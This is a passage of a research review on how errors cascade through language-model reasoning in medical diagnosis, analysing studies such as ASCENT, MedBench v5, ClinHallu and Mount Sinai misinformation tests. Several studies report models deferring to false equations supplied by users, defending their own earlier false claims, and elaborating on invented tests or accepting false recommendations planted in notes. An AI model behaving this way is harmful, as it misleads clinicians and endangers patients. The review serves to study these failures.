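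The researchers tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly without the false equations. Like the separate questions of Zhang and colleagues, this was meant to rule out ignorance as the cause of errors. Even without false equations, the models' accuracy on these questions is below 100%, because each model answered every question several times and its answers varied.

| Model | Accuracy without false equations | With false equations | With false equations and an instruction to correct them |
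|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 88.3% | 38.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 88.4% | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 95.2% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 88.2% | 55.8% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% |

The middle column partly measures obedience to the user. The user's message introduced the false equations with the words "Here are the equations that can be used to solve the problem", and the worked example in the prompt contained correct equations. A model could reasonably treat the false equations as ones it was meant to use. Feng and colleagues draw the same conclusion from a further test. When they explicitly told the models to follow the user's equations, accuracy fell by about as much as it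 did without that instruction.

The last column is therefore more informative. For these results, the prompt warned that the user could be wrong, told the model to point out and correct any errors, and included an example whose first step did this. Five models improved, three got worse, and none came close to its original accuracy. Relative to that accuracy, the losses ranged from 10.02% for GPT-4o-mini to 72.20% for the smaller Mixtral model. Question difficulty did not significantly affect the loss.

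Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning in 400 responses. The models replaced the false equations with the right ones in 9.75% of cases without the instruction to look for errors, and in 48.25% with it. In another 34.75% of cases with the instruction, they tried but left some errors in place or introduced new ones, and in the remaining 17% they corrected nothing. The instruction backfired with the smallest Llama model, which went from almost never attempting a correction to attempting one in about half of its responses. Nearly all of these corrections were wrong.

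Feng and colleagues then wrote the first reasoning step for the three smallest Llama models and let them continue. When that step contained the right corrections, accuracy rose from 41% to 47% for the model with 1 billion parameters, from 38% to 71% for the one with 3 billion, and from 38% to 77% for the one with 11 billion. A wrong correction, or a first step stating that all the equations were correct, raised accuracy much less in the two larger models and lowered it in the smallest.

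Even a perfect correction at the start did not restore the original accuracy. The false equations were still in the user's message, so the models had to solve the rest of the problem with both versions in their input. Similarly, when a doctor adds "ignore the previous diagnosis" to a chat, the earlier diagnosis remains in the model's input.

The timing of the correction also mattered. The researchers let the models reason from the false equations for a while and then inserted the correction. It helped most in the first tenth of the steps and less the later it came. For the smallest model, a correction after the first tenth could leave accuracy lower than no correction at all. This fits the idea that repair gets harder as more steps rely on an error, but a late correction also leaves fewer steps in which to redo the work. In either case, the trace may contain the right equation and still end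 with the wrong answer. The researchers supplied the correction every time, so the results show how much a correction helps, but not whether a model is less likely to notice an error later on.

Feng and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step corrected the user. With this training and the instruction together, its accuracy rose from 85.6% to 95.7% on questions with false equations but fell from 98.0% to 95.7% on questions without them. About a fifth of its corrections were still wrong, a far larger share than that of its answers. Many of the wrong corrections therefore did not lead to wrong answers, presumably because the model worked out the solution in its own way.

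The eight models date from 2024 or earlier. In the version of the study published in *Findings of EMNLP*, Feng and colleagues also tested thinking models, which lost between 4.30% and 19.97% of their accuracy. Most of the older models lost clearly more, although the two ranges overlap.

### Passing a text from model to model

Some systems divide work among several models, so that one model's output becomes part of the next one's input. Diagnostic momentum, in which a label seems more certain each time someone passes it on, suggests that errors would seem more certain as they pass from model to model. But each new model also reads the output afresh and might catch them.

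Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Half had two models and half had three. The models wrote about ten topics, including vaccines, DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Every model after the first received the original question and all earlier answers.

To score an answer, a program splits it into *atomic claims*, single statements that someone could check. It gives each claim two scores between 0 and 1. The rule-based score rises as the claim becomes less similar to the closest fact in a reference list and more similar to known patterns of hallucination. A language model acting as judge supplies the other score. It sorts the claim into one of five categories, such as "factually correct" or "fabricated fact". After averaging over all claims, the program combines the two:

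h = w × h_rule + (1 − w) × h_judge

The weight w is larger when the claims match the reference list well, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of the claims are false. Similarity is also only a rough guide to truth. "The patient has atrial fibrillation" and "the patient does not have atrial fibrillation" share almost all their words, so the judge has to catch contradictions like this one.

Jamshidi and colleagues measure the change in score at each hand-over in a chain of L models as (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁)/hᵢ₋₁, where hᵢ is the score of the i-th answer. They measure the change over the whole chain as the *amplification factor*, h_L/h₁, which is above 1 if hallucination grew and below 1 if it shrank.

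The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two models, a factor of about 0.84, and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three, a factor of about 0.64. Jamshidi and colleagues interpret this as later models filtering out the errors of earlier ones.

Much of the decline may have another cause, judging by the paper's own figures. GPT-5.3's average score over the whole experiment is 0.417564, exactly the average for the first position in the chains. Llama's is 0.272413, exactly the average for the third position. So GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote the first answer and Llama always the third. The score could have fallen just because Llama writes text that scores lower, whatever comes before it.

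The researchers also varied the order of the models, which helps to separate the two. Chains of three that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when the same model wrote first. With the model held constant, the reduction is about a fifth, instead of more than a third. Part of that reduction could still come from GPT-5.3 reusing sentences from better drafts rather than detecting errors.

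Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between successive answers to see what became of them:

| What happened to the claim at the next model | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Kept as it was | 21.3% |
| Weakened, so that it came closer to the facts | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| True, but distorted or removed by the next model | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

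More than a quarter of the claims thus stayed as bad or got worse at each hand-over, though outright growth was rare. In chains of three models, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, even though the hallucination score improved. This was partly because later models removed or blurred true statements as well as removing false ones.

The result is encouraging for text such as an encyclopedia article, where most statements stand alone and a wrong date for the fall of Rome doesn't determine the next sentence. But in the apixaban case, the prescription depends on the false history, and a second model would have to return to the clinic note to find the error. Jamshidi and colleagues describe, but don't report results for, runs with planted errors and with chains of five and seven models, which would show more about lasting errors.

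### How a planted error differs from a model's own

Planted errors may be easier to correct than natural ones in some ways and harder in others.

A model's own errors are outputs it gave a high probability at that point in the text, while planted errors follow a rule. When Feng and colleagues had numbers changed, most of the changes shifted a value by 10%, whether or not the model would ever have made that mistake. Such errors should be less probable to the model and so easier for it to catch. They can also clash with the surrounding text. When Sinha and colleagues changed the answers of models that had written out their reasoning, the new answers no longer matched that reasoning. The researchers generated matching reasoning to remove the clash and still found self-conditioning.

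Recovery from an error also depends on the model's knowledge. Feng and colleagues planted errors only in questions that the model could answer, so it had the knowledge to correct them. Natural errors are more common where knowledge is missing. A model that invents a guideline because it hasn't learned the real one has less information to correct the error with, so a recovery rate from planted errors would overstate how often it recovers. Planted errors are a fairer comparison for a misread note, which the model can reread.

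Other differences make a planted error harder to correct. A false equation in a user's message carries the user's authority, and developers train models to follow users. Feng and colleagues expect such an error to differ from one that arises during reasoning for this reason. A model has no such reason to defer to its own earlier sentence, although Zhang and colleagues found that models defend their own claims anyway. To compare the two directly, researchers would have to put the same false sentence in the user's message in one run and in the model's own trace in another. Feng and colleagues wrote new false equations into some traces, but only as wrong corrections of those already in the user's message. Sinha and colleagues changed only the model's earlier replies, so neither experiment shows how much the location matters.

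GPT-4 detected 87% of its own false claims when it received each one in a new conversation with a direct question about it. During ordinary reasoning, nobody asks that question. The recovery rate r in the two-state model combines the chance that a model checks a statement with the chance that the check succeeds, and this experiment measures only the second.

### Whether newer models recover more often

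Thinking models did better than ordinary models on two quite different tests, the running totals of Sinha and colleagues and the false equations of Feng and colleagues. A difference in training plausibly explains this. Ordinary training uses text written by people, in which the earlier sentences are mostly sound, so a model is first exposed to its own mistakes when it later generates text itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, and Zhang and colleagues consider it the likely cause of snowballing. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output, including the mistakes, and rewards it if it still reaches the right result, which should teach it to recover.

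But more reasoning does not always help. In *When Slower Isn’t Truer*, Fang, Cao and colleagues tested models on questions about images. When an image was incomplete or misleading, models that reasoned at length were more prone to fabricate plausible details than those that answered quickly. A long trace gives a model more chances to correct itself, but also more room to invent details when the input lacks the information it needs. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites 2025 work by Laban and colleagues reporting that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

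It is harder to tell how much of the progress comes from recovering from errors and how much from making fewer of them. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many lookups and additions a model could complete in a single reply and still give the right sum at least 80% of the time. GPT-5, new at the time, completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step if the model never corrected its errors, but a much higher rate could give the same result if it corrected them often. Sinha and colleagues scored only the final sums, so the figures fit either explanation.

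## Experiments on step-by-step diagnosis

### Why the order of information matters

A medical examination question usually describes the whole patient at once. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 29-year-old woman with extreme fatigue and joint pain. The question also lists her blood test results, which include antibodies typical of lupus (an autoimmune disease) and a prolonged clotting time. A model that reads this question has the decisive evidence before it starts to answer.

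In a clinic, information arrives in stages. A doctor can suspect an autoimmune disease from the fatigue and joint pain alone, but can't say which one. Blood tests later point to antiphospholipid syndrome, a disorder that makes blood clots more likely.

If researchers give a model the case in stages, it has already written down its first impression when it reads the blood tests. Suppose it wrote "fibromyalgia", a pain disorder that doesn't explain the antibodies in those tests. The results now conflict with its diagnosis, and researchers can see whether it withdraws the diagnosis or explains the results away. The examination question doesn't create this conflict. A model may still make an early error in its reasoning trace, but the examiner marks only the final answer and has no reference answers for the earlier steps.

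Researchers can give the model the correct impressions for the earlier stages or run a rollout, in which the model works from its own. But even a rollout doesn't capture how an early mistake can affect which tests are ordered. The tests in a written case are already chosen, so the model sees the lupus antibody results whether or not it suspected an autoimmune disease. A doctor who was sure of fibromyalgia might never have ordered that test. Choi and colleagues note that later findings in examination cases often come from tests that someone chose because of an earlier suspicion. A staged case can therefore give a model evidence that would be missing if its own mistake had guided the testing, which probably makes recovery look easier than it is in practice.

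### Flawed early lists and correct final diagnoses

Researchers at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases. Their paper in *JAMA Network Open*, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), covers 16,254 responses in five areas: differential diagnosis (the conditions that could explain the findings so far), choice of tests, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the tests took place between January and December 2025. The models received each case in stages, with the earlier context preserved, and medical students scored every stage against the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference.

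The medical news site 2 Minute Medicine reports that every model failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis, the early list of possible conditions. But when the models had all the relevant information, each reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham. If both rates applied to the same cases, each model failed on the early list but got the final diagnosis right in at least 70% of them.

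A "failure" here is any answer that isn't fully correct, so the apparent large-scale recovery may partly reflect answers that were incomplete rather than false. For example, a model that names only four of five plausible conditions fails the question, but later steps have no false premise to build on.

The study's overall score suggests that many failures were of this partial kind. The score, PrIME-LLM, is the area of a pentagon whose corners plot a model's accuracy in the five domains. If a score of 1 means full marks in every domain, a model with an accuracy below 20% on differential diagnosis could score at most (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.2)/5 = 0.68, even with full marks elsewhere. The best model averaged 0.78, which requires an accuracy of at least 45% on differential diagnosis, so the models must have earned partial credit for many of the lists that counted as failures.

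The study is good evidence that models handle early uncertainty badly, but much weaker evidence about how errors spread. If the preserved context included the models' own lists, the study also suggests that a flawed list rarely kept a model from the right diagnosis once it had all the evidence. To study how errors spread, researchers need a reference answer for each stage and a comparison of how models perform when given correct histories and when given histories they wrote themselves.

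### A test with a reference answer at every stage

Choi and colleagues built such a test from 1,238 questions in MedQA-USMLE, a collection modelled on the US medical licensing examination. They divided each question into the sections of a medical record, such as present illness, physical examination and laboratory results. Every case starts with only the chief complaint, a brief statement of the main symptom. Each later step adds new findings, an *impression* (the disorders to suspect at that point) and the reason for it. Physicians annotated 680 of the questions, starting from drafts by a small language model. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the annotations for the other 558, and reviewers with medical training checked and revised them.

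The dataset contains 3,078 stepwise problems, 2,773 for training and 305 for testing. In the standard test, the model receives all earlier findings, the correct earlier impressions and reasons, and the new findings. It must then give the next impression.

A model can name several disorders at once, so the researchers score it with F1, a measure that combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the model's suggestions that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the reference impressions that the model found. Then

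F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. GPT-5.2, for example, had a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.53. It found more of the right disorders than GPT-4o, but it also listed many that were not in the reference.

Another model, GPT-4.1, compares each suggestion with the reference and classifies it as correct, too specific, too broad, or otherwise wrong. Only suggestions classified as correct get credit, so "COPD" (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) gets none if the reference is "respiratory disorder". This matters for research on how errors spread, because an impression marked wrong can be a reasonable guess at the wrong level of detail, or even the patient's actual disease named too early.

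| Model, with correct earlier impressions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 and later | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after training on ASCENT | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

As in the Mass General Brigham study, models did worst early on, when they had the least information. The best score came from o3-mini, a small thinking model that OpenAI released in early 2025. Choi and colleagues didn't give doctors the test, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2 as the judge raised the scores by 0.08, but the two judges rarely disagreed about whether an answer was correct or entirely wrong.

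### The collapse in the ASCENT rollout

Choi and colleagues then let o3-mini work from its own earlier impressions. Its overall F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.10. When they asked it to write out its reasons before each impression, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.09. The F1 of the Qwen2.5-32B version they had trained on ASCENT fell from 0.54 to 0.01.

| o3-mini, impressions only | Correct earlier impressions | Its own earlier impressions |
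|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Step 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Step 3 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Step 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 0.10 |

They also report that o3-mini produced a wrong impression in 275 of 305 cases and recovered in none of them. They conclude that the spread of errors is "a fundamental obstacle for clinical deployment". Several details of the paper don't fit that conclusion, though taken at face value the result would be the most alarming in the research on error cascades in medicine.

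The drop at step 1, from 0.66 to 0.14, is the most puzzling. The only earlier step is the chief complaint, which has no impression, so the model has no earlier impression of its own to build on. By the paper's definitions, its input at step 1 should be the same in both tests, so its scores should differ only by chance. An error passed on from an earlier impression can't have caused this drop.

The drop at step 1 also accounts for most of the later collapse. F1 can be read roughly as the probability of a correct impression. Suppose a model never recovers, so that one wrong impression makes all later ones wrong. If it started from 0.66 at step 1, it would score 0.66 × 0.74 = 0.49 at step 2, 0.40 at step 3 and 0.25 at step 4. Even these worst-case scores are far above those Choi and colleagues report. Starting from 0.14, the same calculation gives 0.10 at step 2, which matches the reported score.

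The recovery count has a different problem. Choi and colleagues divided the data by original question, so the test set should contain about a tenth of the 1,238 patients, or about 124. At an average of 2.5 steps each, they would yield about 310 problems, close to the actual 305. The 305 "cases" therefore appear to be single steps, and 275 is more than twice the probable number of patients. The remaining 30 are 9.8% of the total, in line with the overall F1 of 0.10. If the program that counted recoveries treated every step as a separate case, no case had a later step in which the model could recover, and the count would be zero for any model.

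In a contrasting experiment from the same paper, Choi and colleagues replaced the most recent correct impression with a flawed one in a subset of 75 cases and measured F1 again. With the correct impression, o3-mini had scored 0.67 on these cases.

| Planted impression | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-32B trained on ASCENT |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Too specific | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| An unrelated diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.63 |
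| Impressions of two steps swapped | 0.68 | 0.61 |

o3-mini lost at most 0.05, and only 0.02 when its record contained an entirely unrelated diagnosis. A model's own mistakes could do more damage, because they are more plausible than an unrelated diagnosis and because this experiment changed only one impression and left the older ones correct. But it's hard to see how they could explain a fall to 0.10, especially as most of o3-mini's first impressions were correct in the standard test.

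Something other than inherited error therefore probably lowered the rollout scores. The instructions to the model could have differed between the two tests, or the program could have failed to extract or match the answers. The researchers might also have had the model write an impression for the chief complaint and passed that on to step 1, although the paper's definition of a case rules this out. Choi and colleagues say they will release their data and code, which others could use to check these explanations. Until someone does, the zero out of 275 should not serve as an estimate of how often models recover.

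The trained model ignored unrelated diagnoses but did much worse when the earlier impression was too broad. Choi and colleagues suggest that it had learned to use the earlier impression as a summary of the case. On their account, a broad impression contains too little information, and an unrelated one conflicts so plainly with the findings that the model discards it.

The training data may be another reason. When new findings were not decisive, the reference repeated the previous impression, with a stock sentence saying that it "is retained". A model that learned this habit would carry a vague impression forward and lose credit each time. If so, training on correct histories made the model better at each step but more dependent on the one before. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite with running totals, where thinking models, which had learned from their own output, did not get worse when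 their history was full of errors.

### Missing, delayed and contradictory evidence

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MedBench v5*, followed unsupported claims through conversations about a case. The work comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and covers newer models than ASCENT does. The researchers took 90 cases and wrote eight versions of each, 720 scenarios in all. One version gives the information complete and in order. The others change it in one or more of these ways:

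- *Omission*: the case lacks important evidence, such as laboratory or imaging results.
- *Contradiction*: the case contains a statement that conflicts with the rest, for instance a positive hepatitis B test in a patient whose other hepatitis markers are negative.
- *Delay*: the test results arrive only in later turns of the conversation.

Another model, acting as judge, reads the whole conversation and marks each claim that the information released up to that turn does not support. From these marks, Ding and colleagues calculate several ratios. Their *unsubstantiated fact ratio* is the share of factual claims, other than numbers, that have no support. It measures how often a model creates unsupported claims. Two further ratios measure what happens next:

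persistence = unsupported claims that reappear in later turns / all unsupported claims introduced

reuse = times the model builds on an unsupported claim in later diagnostic reasoning / opportunities to do so

Ding and colleagues call the second of these "cross-contamination". It comes closest to an error cascade because a later step must use the claim as a premise. A claim that the model merely repeats counts only towards persistence.

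Results were worst when evidence was both missing and delayed. The following table compares that version of the cases with the complete version. The agent cases involve tasks such as planning and long conversations.

| Model and type of case | Unsupported claims | Persistence | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 9% → 11% | 10% → 20% | 7% → 8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, text | 10% → 11% | 19% → 30% | 12% → 13% |
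| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 10% → 12% | 12% → 23% | 8% → 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, images | 13% → 17% | 11% → 35% | 6% → 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, images | 14% → 20% | 11% → 39% | 11% → 34% |
| GPT-5.5, images | 5% → 12% | 5% → 33% | 5% → 20% |
| Kimi K2.6, agent | 17% → 17% | 24% → 37% | 21% → 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, agent | 16% → 16% | 23% → 39% | 10% → 17% |
| Grok 4.20, agent | 19% → 21% | 25% → 37% | 27% → 19% |

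Averaged over the nine rows, unsupported claims rose only from 13% to 15% of factual claims, but persistence doubled from 16% to 33%. Reuse rose from 12% to 18%, though it fell for two of the three models on agent cases. Ding and colleagues conclude that disturbed information affects the spread of hallucinations more than their creation. The figures support this well for persistence but less consistently for reuse. Creation also rose noticeably in cases with images, and more than doubled for GPT-5.5.

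When a contradiction was added to the missing and delayed evidence, average reuse fell from 18% to 7%, below its level in the complete cases, and it fell in all nine rows. Persistence fell to 23% on average, although it rose for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok. Ding and colleagues suggest that an open contradiction can make a model more cautious, but they warn that it doesn't reliably stop the spread. In the apixaban case, a second sentence in the note about the patient's normal heart rhythm might likewise prompt the model to reread the history, whereas missing evidence would not.

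Few of the unsupported claims that persisted for several turns seem to have ended up supporting the final diagnosis. Ding and colleagues also measured what share of the evidence behind that diagnosis was unsupported, and it averaged 8% with complete information and 9% with missing and delayed evidence. But this measure counts all facts equally, and even a small share can include the one fact on which a prescription depends.

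### How readily models revised a diagnosis

MedBench v5 also tests revision more directly. Ding and colleagues defined in advance the points at which new, corrected or conflicting evidence should change the diagnosis, and the judge assessed whether the model then changed its reasoning in a justified direction. On text cases, the three models did so at 94% to 99% of these points, depending on the model and the version of the case. When the evidence required a substantial revision, they wrongly kept their earlier hypothesis at most 9% of the time.

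These figures are hard to reconcile with a repair rate of zero. They come from stronger models than o3-mini and from a different kind of test, but they suggest that current models usually change a diagnosis when someone gives them contrary evidence. Recovery is harder in the apixaban case, because no new evidence arrives and the model would have to reread the note without being prompted.

The models had more trouble with images. When evidence was missing and delayed, they revised their reasoning appropriately at 78% to 87% of the relevant moments. Premature closure rose from 0% to 33% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 0% to 53% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell from 40% to 33% for GPT-5.5.

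Several of these percentages rest on very few events. The tests used only 15 cases with images, 25 with agents and 50 with text, and each ratio covers only the cases to which it applies. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 0% of contradictions in the complete text cases and 100% in the text cases with omitted evidence. Neither version contains a planted contradiction, so both percentages probably describe a handful of accidental conflicts. The paper's text and tables also differ on which models took part in some of the tests, and this report uses the names in the tables.

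The conversations may also differ in length. Ding and colleagues let the number of turns vary with the version of the case, and delayed evidence requires later turns. An unsupported claim has more chances to reappear in a longer conversation, so length alone could explain some of the rise in persistence.

Finally, the figures depend on the judge. Ding and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings for 440 answers to open medical questions. The weighted *kappa* was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only fair agreement, even though the human raters were fairly consistent with each other. The comparison covered the quality of whole answers, not labels for persistence or reuse, which may be easier or harder to assign. Versions of a case can still be compared if the judge's bias is constant, but not if the judge finds unsupported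 claims more easily when evidence is missing.

### Correcting one stage of an image diagnosis

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ClinHallu*, tested the effect of early errors by correcting them and letting the model write the rest again. They used 7,031 questions about medical images and 11 models, and had each model divide its reasoning into three stages:

1. *Visual recognition*: what the image shows, for instance bright fluid in a scan of the brain.
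2. *Knowledge recall*: the relevant medical fact, for instance that fluid is bright in one type of MRI scan, called T2-weighted, and dark in another, called T1-weighted.
3. *Reasoning integration*: the conclusion from the two, here that the scan is T2-weighted.

The researchers compared each stage with a reference version. Before judging the second stage, they replaced the model's first stage with the reference, and before judging the third, they replaced the first two. A hallucination in the third stage therefore can't come from a false premise in the first two.

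Every model was weakest at the first stage, describing the image. Averaged over the four question sets, between 26% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 66% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) of image descriptions contained a hallucination. For recalled knowledge, the range was 4% to 46%. With a correct description and correct knowledge, eight of the 11 models had an error rate below 10% in the conclusion. MedGemma-4B had the highest rate, 31%, partly because some of its responses were incomplete. The apixaban case has the same pattern, with sound reasoning that starts from a misread record.

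Yang and colleagues then measured how many percentage points of accuracy the models gained when the researchers corrected one or both of the early stages:

| Collection of questions | Description corrected | Knowledge corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 15.5 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 12.7 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| MedFrameQA (several images per question) | 13.2 | 15.7 | 24.7 |
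| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | 13.8 | 33.4 | 43.4 |

Wrong answers to the simple radiology questions in VQA-RAD mostly began with a misreading of the image, while those to the expert questions in MedXpertQA more often began with false or missing knowledge. On VQA-RAD, correcting the image description turned 73% of wrong answers into right ones, while correcting the knowledge did so for 29%. On MedXpertQA, the figures were 42% and 64%.

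These gains probably overstate the harm that early errors do, because the reference stages can add useful information as well as remove errors. A strong model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the stages, and Yang and colleagues kept only those that supported the correct answer. For example, a model that is told fluid is bright in T2-weighted scans and dark in T1-weighted ones has most of the answer to a question about the type of scan. A weaker model might gain from this help even if its own recollection contained no false statement.

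Chance also changes some answers. On MedXpertQA, 22% of answers that had been right became wrong after the researchers corrected the description. A correct description shouldn't make a right answer wrong, so some answers probably change whenever a model rewrites the rest of its response, and some wrong answers will become right for the same reason. Researchers could measure this effect by letting the models continue from their own unchanged descriptions and counting how many answers differ.

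The published rates also show that a hallucination in the first-stage description often did not lead to a wrong answer. On VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-32B hallucinated in 47.8% of its descriptions but answered 78.6% of the questions correctly. Even if every wrong answer followed a hallucinated description, the model still answered correctly after more than half of its hallucinated descriptions (26.4% of all questions). In those cases, it may have noticed the error, not used the false detail, or guessed correctly, but the rates alone are not enough to tell which.

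Judging by human checks, the labels in ClinHallu are more reliable than those in MedBench v5. Two evaluators with medical backgrounds labelled a tenth of the questions and agreed with the automatic judge on 90% to 94% of labels, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.87. The evaluators agreed with each other only slightly more often. Yang and colleagues point out that short questions about images differ from long reports and real clinical decisions. The fixed order of the stages may also matter, since a model that has to describe the image, recall a fact and then conclude has little chance to re-examine the image.

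### Correct diagnoses that models give up

Models can also abandon a correct diagnosis as they receive more information. Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Stella Wang of cases that unfold in sequence, in which models identified the correct diagnosis at an intermediate stage but dropped it when later evidence resembled the pattern of a different disease. Wang calls this "convergence regression" and reports a 30% gap, apparently between how often models reached the right diagnosis at some point and how often they kept it. A test that gives all the information at once would record only the wrong answer, not the earlier correct diagnosis.

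In such a case, the early step is correct and a later one causes the damage, so anchoring on the first impression would have helped. The two-state model allows for this, since a clean chain can become corrupted at any step. But it treats the error rate e and the repair rate r as independent, and in diagnosis they may be linked. An AI model that gives up its hypotheses easily will correct more of the wrong ones but lose more of the right ones.

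A hypothetical model corrects 60% of its wrong first diagnoses and abandons 20% of its right ones. If 70% of its first diagnoses are right, its final accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 74%, a gain of four percentage points. If 80% are right, its final accuracy is 76%, a loss of four points. Studies that report a model's recovery rate therefore also need to report how often it abandons correct diagnoses.

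## Experiments that put a false statement before a model or a clinician

The models in ASCENT and MedBench v5 mostly reasoned from true findings, although Ding and colleagues planted contradictions in some of their cases. Real records also contain false entries. When a doctor works with a model, a false entry can affect the patient's care if the model accepts it from the record and the doctor then accepts it from the model. Researchers have studied both steps in the same way, by presenting a statement they know to be false and observing how the model or clinician responds.

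Suppose a referral letter wrongly says that the patient in the apixaban case has a history of atrial fibrillation. A model can *repeat* the diagnosis by copying it into a summary. It can *elaborate* on it, for instance by adding that high blood pressure probably caused the irregular rhythm. Or it can *base a recommendation* on it by proposing apixaban. Only the last is a full error cascade. Repetition and elaboration still matter because they leave false text in the chart for the next reader, and elaboration makes that text look better supported than it is.

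### Invented tests, signs and diseases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models would elaborate on invented medical details in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease, and had physicians check them. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

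The models elaborated on the false statement in 66% of cases on average, with rates for individual models ranging from about 50% to 82%. When the researchers added a line to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate, the average fell to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues had similarly found that adding randomness did not help. Short versions of the cases produced slightly more elaboration than long ones with the same medical content.

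In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, an announcement from the New York hospital group where most of the work took place, co-author Eyal Klang says the warning cut errors "nearly in half". That overstates the average reduction, which was a third, though GPT-4o's was larger. All 300 cases contained an invented detail, so a model that became suspicious of everything would also have improved its score. Cases without inventions would be needed to show whether the warning also makes models doubt tests that are real but rare.

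The 66% rate measures how often elaboration occurred, not how often treatment was wrong. A model might write two confident sentences about serum neurostatin, an invented test, in a patient with pneumonia and still recommend the right antibiotic, because the choice of antibiotic doesn't depend on that test. The two sentences would then be isolated false statements, like the "retired teacher" in the apixaban trace.

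### One false recommendation in a hospital note

The same group published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* puts its size at nine models and more than a million prompts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* gives 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, and so does a *Lancet* commentary that appears in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. The false statements came from three sources:

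- Real discharge notes, the summaries that a hospital writes when a patient leaves. Two physicians added one false recommendation to each.
- Health myths from social media. Physicians picked 140 of them from more than 760 posts.
- 300 short clinical scenarios, which physicians wrote and checked.

One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted the advice. The neutral prompt asked the model whether the text contained anything medically incorrect. Ten other versions of the prompt framed the same content with a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to the authority of a senior clinician.

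Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, gives the acceptance rates for two of the sources, and Science-Based Medicine gives most of those for different wordings:

| False statements and wording of the prompt | Accepted |
|---|---|
| All sources, neutral wording | 32% |
| Discharge notes, neutral wording | 46% |
| Social-media myths, neutral wording | 9% |
| All sources, "a senior clinician endorses this" | 35% |
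| All sources, "ignoring this could have serious consequences" | 34% |
| All sources, "many people support this" | about one in eight |

In Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, Klang concludes that a claim's style influences these models more than its accuracy does. The gap between discharge notes and social media seems to support him, but the two sets also differ in content. The myths included claims about rectal garlic and the idea that certain foods can replace prescription anticoagulants. The models' training data probably contained many such claims along with their refutations. The false recommendations in the notes were duller and more plausible, such as avoiding citrus fruit before a laboratory test. The clinical scenarios also suggest that style is not the whole explanation. Physicians wrote them to be realistic, yet models accepted few of the false statements in them, which would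 be surprising if a clinical tone were enough to make a model accept a claim.

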